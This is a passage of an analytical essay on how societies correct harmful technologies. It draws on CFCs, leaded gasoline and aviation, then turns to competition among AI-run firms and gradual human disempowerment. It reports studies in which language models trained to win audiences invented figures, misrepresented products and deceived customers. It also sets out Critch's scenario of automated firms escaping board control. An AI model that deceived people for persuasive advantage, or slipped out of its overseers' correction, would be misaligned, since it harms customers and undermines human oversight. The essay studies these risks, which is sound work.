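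| Airline accidents | 1956 to 1958 for American air traffic control: 2 years | Airlines, manufacturers, taxpayers and passengers | Safer equipment and procedures, developed as needed | Yes, through inspections, licenses and flight recorders |
| Greenhouse gases | 1965 to the present: 61 years without a lasting global fall | Fossil fuel producers and almost everyone who uses energy | Poor at first, now good for electricity and cars | Fairly well for carbon dioxide from fuel, less well for methane |

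The ozone case began when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFC producers organized skeptics against the two chemists. Governments adopted a plan of action in 1977, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012) describes as the first treaty to achieve universal ratification.

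The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required industrial countries to halve CFC production by 1998, but governments later tightened it, and American production had ended by 1996, according to MIT Technology Review (2007). Developing countries had more time, and richer countries paid for much of their conversion through the Multilateral Fund. According to the fund's own timeline, developing countries had cut CFCs by 50 percent in 2005 and 85 percent in 2007.

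Industry opposition continued after the treaty. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* quotes a 1988 letter to the US Senate from the head of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, saying that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Within weeks the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Rapid Transition Alliance points out that by the time of the treaty some of the larger producers could expect to profit from substitutes. It also describes the GreenFreeze refrigerator, which uses hydrocarbons instead of CFCs. Greenpeace introduced it in the early 1990s, after the treaty, and more than a billion are now in use.

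Compliance was not perfect. In 2018 scientists found that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a banned gas, were falling more slowly than official production figures implied. They traced much of the extra emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The violation had gone on for several years, but scientists were able to detect it from air samples without the violators reporting it.

Countries have now eliminated more than 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). Thirteen years was quick for reaching a treaty, but it was slow given that the gases persist for decades. The scientific assessment cited in *World Ozone Day* does not expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until 2066. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that unusual weather made that year's Antarctic hole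 the largest in a decade, but that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

The early warning about leaded gasoline changed very little. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but no company could patent it. After several refinery workers died of lead poisoning, doctors warned a federal conference in 1925 that exhaust would slowly poison the public. The makers replied that nobody had proved this. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research on whether its product was safe.

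The geochemist Clair Patterson, whose work did not depend on the lead industry, argued in 1965 that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. The US government set its first limits on lead in gasoline in 1973. By then, car makers also needed unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet clean-air rules. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars.

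Airlines correct themselves faster because crashes are hard to hide and frighten customers. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created a new aviation agency within about two years. In 1974, however, a United crew nearly hit a ridge in Virginia, and United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA jet hit the same ridge, killing 92 people. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots at all airlines. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

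The Boeing 737 MAX shows that this record may not last. Boeing was competing hard with Airbus, and the American regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own staff. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the regulator let the model keep flying until a second crash in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Governments signed agreements to limit greenhouse gases in 1992, 1997 and 2015, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990. There have been partial successes. Britain has roughly halved the emissions produced on its territory since 1990, and the cost of solar electricity fell by about 90 percent between 2009 and 2019. But a country that cuts its emissions pays most of the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each government set its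 own target and has no penalty for missing it.

### Which conditions made the difference?

Substitutes make harmful technologies easier to phase out, but they explain less than one might expect about which ones are phased out. Leaded gasoline had a substitute from the beginning and still lasted half a century, while companies developed substitutes for CFCs partly because they expected regulation. Being able to check compliance doesn't guarantee success either, since governments can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel use fairly accurately and still miss their targets.

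A clearer difference is whether someone powerful stood to gain from the correction. Car makers wanted unleaded fuel, DuPont could sell new refrigerants, and airlines lose passengers after a crash. Companies that sell clean energy have become large only recently, and they face some of the biggest industries in the world. Rules can also create this incentive. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join risked losing markets rather than taking them from countries that had joined.

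The cases also show why it matters who pays for looking for harm. Regulators learned little about lead while its makers funded the research. Accident investigators and NASA's reporting system work independently of the airlines, and they have found dangers that individual airlines missed or kept to themselves.

These conclusions rest on four cases picked by people who already knew how they ended. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and four cases can illustrate at most four of them, so several explanations will fit equally well. Asbestos is a useful check on those explanations. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported its dangers in 1898. Inspectors could identify it and builders had alternatives for many uses, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. That delay fits the idea that correction needs a powerful beneficiary, but it is easy to decide afterward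 that no beneficiary was powerful enough. Lists of cases like these also leave out harms that nobody has noticed, which makes the record look better than it is.

### Does technology follow its own logic?

In all of these cases, people were correcting a technology that had already spread. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that people had much choice about whether it spread. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" for any method people adopt because it is the most efficient, including machines, administration and propaganda. He argued that once a more efficient method exists, those who refuse it lose to those who use it. Each technique also creates problems that people try to solve with more technique, as when cars lead to traffic jams and then to systems for managing traffic. Ellul concluded that people do not choose among techniques but only register which one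 is most efficient.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, developed the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, a school might start to teach whatever a machine can grade. "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (*Daedalus*, 1980) discusses a mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. It suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. This could happen without anyone planning it. But Winner was less fatalistic than Ellul. He thought people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix its form.

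Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, proposed a more precise mechanism in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that some combinations of technology and social organization bring societies more wealth or military power. Societies with these combinations conquer others, outcompete them or are copied by them, so the combinations spread whether or not people like the results. This mechanism doesn't require technology to have a will of its own. Dafoe also held that local groups may decide which design wins in a particular town or decade, while competition between states narrows the possibilities over larger areas and longer periods.

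Japan's history fits this account. Its rulers restricted firearms during two centuries of peace and relative isolation, but after American steam warships arrived in 1853, Japan industrialized and built a modern army within a few decades. Dafoe's mechanism may also help explain why countries gave up CFCs more readily than coal and oil. They could give up CFCs without weakening their armies or industries, whereas cheap energy from coal and oil supported both.

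Historians and sociologists who favor a social-shaping view reply that people decide what a technology is for and which version survives. The bicycle is a standard example. Young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders thought it dangerous. The low "safety" bicycle eventually won because it suited more kinds of rider and air-filled tires made it fast enough for racers. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects premodern societies whose technology developed in surprisingly different ways, argues that more paths are possible than people assume, and considers whether such cases are relevant to the modern era. There is reason to doubt that they are, since rival states now copy one another much faster.

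The historian Alex Roland argues that people have a choice about technology even in war, where competition is fiercest. In FPRI's *War and Technology* (2009), he accepts that technology shapes warfare more than any other outside force, but denies that it is deterministic, writing that it "opens doors". In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička explains that people choose twice, first when they invent something and open the door, and again when they decide whether to go through. Those who want to go through may also pay others to open the door, as governments do when they fund weapons research. Several governments have built nuclear weapons but none has used one in war since 1945, which shows that the second choice is real.

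Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, concludes that nothing in human behavior is deterministic. This answers Ellul well but Dafoe less well, because Dafoe's argument requires only that those who refuse a powerful technology tend to lose ground. A king who freely rejects cannons may still lose his kingdom. People have more freedom when they can change the terms of competition together, as countries did through the trade rules in the Montreal Protocol. They are less likely to try if they think the outcome is settled, which is one reason Dotson (2015) treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as antidemocratic.

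### If the technology replaces the people who steer

AI could take over the monitoring, analysis and negotiating that people have used to steer earlier technologies, as well as the ordinary work that gives people leverage over companies and governments. When CFCs damaged the ozone layer, chemists measured the damage and diplomats negotiated a treaty. Autopilots came closer to replacing people, since they do much of a pilot's work, but pilots stayed on board, reported what went wrong and shared the danger with their passengers.

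This would affect each kind of unplanned steering differently. If machines did the buying and selling, prices could still show that tin was scarce. But only individuals know how much their goals matter to them, as Hayek stressed, and prices reflect those goals only as far as people have money to spend. Lindblom's process depends on people who can make trouble for a government that ignores them. Ostrom's monitors either use the resource themselves or answer to those who do. Farmers who use an AI system to monitor their canal may get better readings, but if none of them can still judge the flow of water, they will have trouble telling when the readings are wrong.

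AI might also help societies steer technology, for example by spotting methane leaks in satellite images or finding patterns in thousands of accident reports. And people may resist being replaced, a possibility that Jedlička says forecasts of gradual disempowerment neglect. Governments have already begun to pass laws on AI, whereas they took decades longer to act on lead.

But Dror's conditions for muddling through fit AI badly, because both the problems and the means of addressing them are changing quickly. People made aviation safe by learning from one crash at a time, and after each crash the investigators, courts and other airlines could still act on what they had learned. If an AI failure causes people to lose the ability to investigate or to enforce decisions, the next failure will be harder to correct. A delay as long as the one over leaded gasoline would then be much more dangerous,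 because some of the people needed to correct the problem might no longer have the skills or authority to do so.

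## Does competition push technology away from what people want?

Competition sometimes helps correct a harmful technology, as it did with unsafe airliners. But Dafoe's argument about rival states suggests that competition can also spread arrangements nobody likes. Several writers on AI have extended this worry to firms and AI systems, using an argument modeled on natural selection.

### The selection argument

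Suppose that some trucking companies give their drivers long rest breaks and others do not. Companies without the breaks deliver more per driver, so they grow faster, and they run each new depot like the old ones. The argument also assumes that some of the things people care about, such as rested drivers, slow growth down. If all of this is true, the companies that give the least rest will eventually own most of the trucks, even though no company has changed its policy and nobody has decided that drivers should be tired.

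How long this takes depends on the growth rates. Let R be the resources of a ruthless type and C those of a careful type, growing at annual rates r and c:

R(t)/C(t) = (R(0)/C(0)) × ((1 + r)/(1 + c))^t

If the ruthless type starts with 1 percent of all resources, the ratio of its resources to the other type's starts at 1/99, and the two are equal once that ratio has grown 99-fold. If the ruthless type grows 6 percent a year and the other grows 5 percent, this takes ln 99 / ln(1.06/1.05), or about 485 years. If they grow 50 percent and 30 percent, it takes about 32 years. No national economy has grown that fast for long, but some forecasters think one run mostly by machines could.

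A tax on the ruthless type can cancel its advantage. In the slow economy, taking one-sixth of its gains would cut its growth to 5 percent and keep the two types' shares constant. In the fast economy, the tax would have to be 40 percent. Taxing both types at the same rate would not be enough, since taking half of both types' gains only delays the crossing from year 485 to about year 944. A law that requires rest breaks has the same effect as the targeted tax because it makes every company bear the cost. Either remedy has to apply to all the competitors. If trucking companies can move to a country without the law, countries that have it are under pressure to drop it.

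The argument also depends heavily on inheritance. In the slow economy, if just under 1 percent of the ruthless type's resources passed each year to heirs or managers who cared about rest, its share would not grow.

A type can lose share and still get richer. In the fast economy, the careful type becomes more than 4,000 times richer during the 32 years the ruthless type takes to catch up. This disempowerment is relative, and it would become absolute only if something people need, such as land, were in fixed supply, or if the larger type could take what the smaller one has.

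### From fish farms to a production web

In the essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each also releases waste that costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, every farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so he does it, and the others follow until they all earn nothing again.

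Alexander took the name Moloch from an Allen Ginsberg poem and used it for any competition in which people sacrifice something they value to get ahead but end up worse off. He named four things that had limited such competition: spare resources, physical limits (workers have to sleep), the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three. For instance, machines don't sleep, and software can copy itself until it has used up any surplus.

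Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) is about competition between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. People can pursue the easy ones by trying many things and keeping what works. For example, it is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. This is Goodhart's law on a larger scale than at Wells Fargo. Christiano expected people to notice some failures and improve their measures, while the harder goals gradually lost influence over what society does. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

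In "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described how competition could push a whole economy away from what people want. In his scenario, companies buy software that first assists their managers and then replaces them. The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing firms eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Each company aims, roughly, to maximize production. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them, and by the time they find out, the factories are too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually run short.

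Critch calls the competitive pressure in this story a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the result does not depend on who takes part. Replacing the owner of Hammer Co., for example, would change little. A shared rule may still stop such a process, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

Christiano objected in the comments that Critch had left out a step. A firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could automate as fully and produce as efficiently as its competitors, then give the proceeds to the shareholders. If oxygen ran short, the firm would work as hard to secure it for them as other firms worked to secure electricity for their factories. Its AI would also warn the board about where things were heading. If people lost out anyway, Christiano argued, some AI system must have failed its owner, which is the familiar problem of aligning one system. Another commenter suggested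 that AI systems loyal to different owners could work out how to cooperate.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the board meets the automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels them, even though the machine warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. All the boards would prefer that everyone kept the meetings, but they fail to agree on it. Critch therefore wants more research on bargaining between companies. He also points out that a nearly perfect system isn't a perfect one, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That comparison assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them, and much of his disagreement with Christiano is about whether that would happen.

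Christiano and Critch also differ on what it costs to look after people. Christiano thinks the cost is very small even over cosmological time. Critch accepts this for the long run but thinks that firms with no aim beyond growth could win early, while AI is spreading fast. In the worked example, the careful type gives up about 1 percent of its resources every year, however rich it becomes. Suppose instead that the cost is a fixed sum, such as the price of feeding a stable population, and equals 1 percent of the careful type's resources at the start. With growth of 6 percent a year before this cost, the careful type ends up about 17 percent poorer than it would have been without the cost, and the ruthless type's share rises from 1 percent to only 1.2 percent, no matter how long they compete. This supports Christiano about the long run, but the cost could still bankrupt a firm with very thin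 margins in the first year.

Even if Christiano is right, the aligned firms he describes serve their shareholders, and a person who owns no shares and has lost their job to a machine would have no claim on those firms.

### When an agreement would not help

In a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?" (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what problems would remain if engineers learned to align individual AI systems. He assumes that people won't be able to compete as workers in the long run, but he distinguishes the work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children get the protection they want without standing guard themselves. AI systems could likewise do work directed by human values.

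Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay treats two different problems as one. In the first, every farmer on the lake would be better off if all the filters ran, so a credible agreement would solve the problem, though it may be hard to reach. Arms races often have the same structure. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because everyone wants a way out and better technology may make commitments easier to keep. He is more worried about the second problem, in which some competitors have values that give them an advantage and no wish to stop.

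Whether good values are at a disadvantage depends on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. Someone who wants to make people happy and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips both need money, factories and allies first, and they can acquire them in the same way. They differ only in how they eventually use these resources. In the worked example, the careful type could reinvest everything, grow at 6 percent and spend the proceeds on its values later. But some spending can't wait, such as buying food for people who need it this year.

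Carlsmith lists other ways the assumption may fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or exploit people. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, which gives an enemy something to threaten. They may stop to consider whether a plan is right while a less reflective rival goes ahead, or spend more on making sure their successors share their values.

Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival with "locust" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, whereas even the paperclip maker wants to keep some resources for paperclips. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn nearly all of it to arrive at the next one slightly sooner. It would have no reason to accept a truce, because it values the race itself. Carlsmith admits that he chose this rival for its ability to beat good values, and that real competition may never produce it. But he thinks competition pushes in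 that direction, because a competitor gains an edge when it starts to value growth for its own sake.

How much locusts could take from others depends on whether defense takes fewer resources than attack. If whoever reaches a resource first can easily hold it, careful groups keep what they have and lose only what the locusts reach first. If attack takes fewer resources, careful groups must match the locusts' weapons or risk losing everything. One commenter on the talk thought defense was about 80 percent likely to have the advantage in space, and so put the expected loss from leaving locusts alone at about 20 percent of the future's value. Nobody has seen such a war, so these numbers are little more than guesses. On Earth, courts and police do much of the defending, so a slow-growing company can keep its land as long as a court will uphold its title against a richer rival.

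Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require people to restrain competition, at least from locust-like values. He finds this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to keep a dangerous value system from arising could also become a tyranny or end learning and experiment. The danger would be greatest with a singleton.

### How competition can produce cooperation

Human kindness developed under fierce competition, which is hard to explain if competition destroys everything except the drive to grow. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this point in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk. A group whose members help one another can beat the same number of individuals fighting alone. Affection and friendship are therefore useful in competition, and so is anger at cheats, because it deters cheating. Millidge regards justice,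 honor and even liberalism as ways for large societies to keep their members cooperating.

He also doubts that one winning type would replace all the others. Plankton compete intensely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet they remain diverse. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a species loses its advantage as it becomes more common because others gain more by specializing against it. The worked example leaves this out, since the ruthless type keeps the same advantage forever. If customers and rivals learned to guard against that type, so that its advantage fell to zero once it held 20 percent of all resources, its share would stop there.

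Cooperation of this kind needs certain conditions. Competitors have to meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and have something to gain from dealing with one another. They also need roughly equal power. Suppose that two firms each gain 3 from every honest deal. A firm that cheats gains 5 once, but its partner then retaliates, which leaves the cheat with 1 from each later deal. If p is the chance that there will be another deal, honesty pays when

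3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

which is true when p is at least one-half. Now suppose that one firm is so strong that it still gets 3 after its partner retaliates. Cheating then costs it nothing later, so honesty never pays, however likely the two are to deal again.

Millidge accepts that some AI systems might become much more powerful than others, but argues that even the strongest may be weaker than all the others together, so they can form a coalition against it. AI systems might also cooperate more easily than people do, since they could remember more and perhaps inspect one another's reasoning. But if they could calculate exactly when cheating would go unpunished, they would have less use for general rules such as "do not steal."

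None of this guarantees people a place in the coalition. One participant in the online discussion of the talk replied that humans have cooperated with those of similar power, but that their treatment of other species is "not encouraging." I think this is the most serious weakness in Millidge's case, because AI may reduce the influence that makes people worth cooperating with. The argument is most reassuring while people still control money, courts and electricity, which is when they need reassurance least.

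Another commenter, on the version of *When Does Competition Lead to Recognisable Values* posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that human values are more arbitrary than Millidge allows, because evolution could have produced tool-using social animals with instincts very different from ours. The economist Robin Hanson is suspicious of the wish to restrain competition. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, he suggests that weak selection between cultures in recent centuries has let people drift back toward the attitudes of foragers, who relied on shared norms to keep dangerous competition in check. He may be right about where the wish came from, but that doesn't settle whether people should act on it.

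Natural selection may also be the wrong comparison. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, responds to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that selection would make AI systems selfish. They agree that natural selection is ruthless and leads to cooperation only under specific conditions. But they compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can choose the docile ones. As long as people decide which models to copy, they can select for obedience and honesty. This depends on whether buyers can recognize those traits, since a customer who picks the most convincing sales agent may not get the most honest one.

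### Training language models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated readers, all played by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, chose their favorite. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Another OpenAI model then checked the messages written for 1,024 new items in each task.

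The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model playing against itself would win 50 percent of contests.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
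| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Most of the changes were for the worse, but some were small. Llama's misrepresentation rose by 14 percent, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The number of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures rose much more, from about 17 to about 49. Llama invented fewer figures on social media after training and still won more contests. Populist language in campaign statements, which El and Zou also count as misalignment, rose from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama.

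The tradeoff was less clear-cut than it appears in the paper's abstract. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two versions of Llama trained in different ways. In the version with the 6.3 percent gain, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 percent. The abstract's election figures also combine results from different models.

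El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described only by traits such as age, education and income. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19 and 18 percent. Invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average. Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell by about 6 percent, though it had risen by 22 percent with the first audience.

The checks were also narrow. The disinformation check looked for any number not in the source, so it would miss a false claim without numbers. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back." The simulated readers had no independent way to discover a lie or punish one, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people might do both.

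In a test of whether the sales training worked on real people, 38 participants chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. This test measured persuasion, not honesty. In simulated contests, the deception that the checks could detect can explain very little of the gain. Llama won about 6 points more of these contests, but only 0.3 percent more of its pitches were deceptive, so discarding those pitches would have lost the seller almost none of its wins. In the terms of the selection argument, honesty was only a slight competitive disadvantage here, and a small penalty for deception might have been enough to protect it.

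It is also unclear how much of the damage came from competition, because El and Zou did not train a comparison model on messages that the audience had not selected. The training itself may have caused some of it. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), models trained on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became less truthful, but training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered truthfulness to a similar extent. El and Zou trained their models on the models' own writing, which may do less harm, but only a comparison could show how much harm it does.

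No independent team seems to have replicated their experiment, but related work has found similar effects. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one model deceived customers in 21 percent of cases before training, 23 to 25 percent after training that favored the business, and 17 to 18 percent after training that favored honesty. The paper calls this directional evidence because the differences are small. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by bargaining agents, and *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) calls it a recurring finding that agents behave worse when honesty conflicts with profit.

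Competition can also harm the competitors. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a year in which five firms run by language models sold the same product. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they cut prices below cost until 87 percent of them went bankrupt, and the surviving firm then charged more than three times its cost. The other two models tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, behaved differently under the same conditions, so the outcome depended on the participants as well as the market.

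Rules also changed behavior, but not under every kind of pressure. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared simulated markets with and without warranties, where sellers had a reputation to lose in both. Warranties nearly eliminated deception when sellers faced higher fees or heavy debts, but when rivals started a price war, deception was about as common as in markets without warranties.

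## Would people keep economic influence if machines did most of the work?

When competition pushes a firm to replace its workers, the firm also stops paying them, and wages are how most people get a share of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues build their theory of gradual disempowerment on this kind of dependence. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because none of them could run without people. Their argument consists of six claims:

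1. Economies, states and cultures respond to what people do and broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labor and thought. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
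4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. For example, a company can use its wealth to influence policy.
6. If enough of them drift together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The argument rests mainly on the claim about dependence, which nobody can test directly because no society has ever run without human labor. Retired people are a partial counterexample, since most in rich countries live in reasonable security while doing little paid work. But they live among workers who expect to retire too, so their position doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

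### How people could lose their place in the economy

People are on both sides of most transactions today. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that about 60 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) pays for labor, a share they describe as stable for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, by the figures they cite. The first figure divides GDP by who receives the income and the second by what it buys, so they shouldn't be added. Kulveit and colleagues describe a cycle in which people earn money by working and spend it on what they want, and firms produce what sells.

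If machines do the work, the cycle breaks because people no longer earn wages for it. Consumer spending need not fall as far as wages, because shareholders could spend their profits on yachts and private doctors. The 70 percent might hardly change, but a much smaller group would then decide what the economy produces.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. A calculator can add up a column of figures, but someone has to decide which figures to add. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such judgments too, which would leave people with fewer kinds of work to move to.

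They describe four pressures on firms to replace people with machines. The first is the competition that forced Hammer Co. to automate. The second is scale. A firm that wants a second accountant has to find someone with years of training, but it can copy software for the price of the computing power. The third is regulation, which makes employers pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people and almost nothing comparable for AI. The fourth is that people and firms act on what they expect. A student who thinks machines will soon translate everything won't spend years learning to translate, so customers will have fewer human translators to choose from, even if the machines are still mediocre.

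Legislators could tax automated work to remove the advantage it gets from regulation. The effect of expectations is also partly self-limiting, because when fewer people train as translators, those who remain can charge more. The effects of competition and scale are harder to offset because they come from what the machines can do.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people stay well off, but most of the economy might eventually consist of building and running computers for purposes unrelated to people. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or firms might stop maintaining food supply chains because other customers pay more. Some goods would still be very cheap, so a family might have unlimited entertainment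 but be unable to pay the rent.

### Why wages could rise before they collapse

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the danger with a wage curve that rises at first, then collapses before machines have taken over all work. They based the curve on simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can.

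Their model divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more of the list. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the others. A hotel with robot cleaners still can't take more guests if nobody is available to check them in. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, total output is

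Y = A / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

where m is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the amount of capital (machines, computers and buildings), L is the number of workers and A is productivity. The formula holds while labor is scarce enough that firms use people only for tasks machines can't do. The wage is the amount that one more worker would add to output.

Automation affects this wage in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the remaining human tasks, but displaced workers then compete for those tasks, which pushes the wage down. New capital raises wages because it makes people scarce again relative to machines. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. The table applies their formula to their starting values, with the initial wage set to 100.

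| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same | Capital needed to keep the wage at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | Initial amount |
| 70% | 83 | 1.2 times as much |
| 80% | 44 | 1.75 times as much |
| 90% | 36 | 3.5 times as much |
| 95% | 36 | 7.2 times as much |
| 100% | 36 | No amount is enough |

If capital stays the same, wages are lowest when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks. At that point, some work can still only be done by people, but there isn't enough of it for everyone. So some people take jobs that machines could do, and earn no more than it would cost to use a machine.

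In the simulations, wages can rise for a while because capital grows. If machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If full automation takes only five years, they collapse after about three. Output meanwhile booms, eventually growing by 18 percent a year in the 20-year scenario.

Korinek and Suh chose the five- and 20-year periods to match a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, so these are scenarios, not forecasts. Their basic model has a single household that represents everybody and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household gets richer because it also receives the profits. The simulations show what could happen to wages, but whether people become poor depends on who owns the machines.

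### How much redistribution would it take?

Suppose that GDP triples from 100 to 300, labor's share falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, and wage earners own no capital. Total wages fall from 60 to 30, and capital income rises from 40 to 270. To bring wage earners' income back to 60, the government has to give them 30, which requires a tax of about 11 percent on capital income. To bring their share back to 60 percent of GDP, or 180, it has to give them a total of 150, which requires a tax of about 56 percent.

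The lower tax prevents an absolute loss. But these people used to receive 60 percent of all income and now receive 20 percent, so others can outbid them for anything in limited supply. If the price of what they buy doubles because automated businesses compete for the same land and energy, they need 120 to live as they did before, and the tax has to be 33 percent.

GDP also includes money that owners need to replace worn-out machines. If this takes a third of capital income, only 180 is left to tax, and the two tax rates rise to 17 and 83 percent. The example leaves out tax avoidance and any effect of the tax on growth, both of which would matter much more at 83 percent than at 17. In such a rich economy, meeting basic needs would be fairly cheap if prices stayed stable, but preserving people's share of influence would be very expensive.

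### Would people still own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that the end of wages would not disempower everyone. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to owners of capital, who are people. If they did earn wages, competition between cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax anything left over at more than 50 percent. Like Christiano, the critic thinks owners can automate fully and still collect the profits, so he sees no reason competition would lead to AI systems owning property.

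The critic accepts that this would concentrate wealth in few hands, but he doubts that those few people would also lose control, since they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. He guesses that it is about ten times less likely for everyone to lose power after engineers have solved the technical alignment problem than for either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI to occur.

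This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose its economic power, but people who owned nothing would still have no say in what the economy was for.

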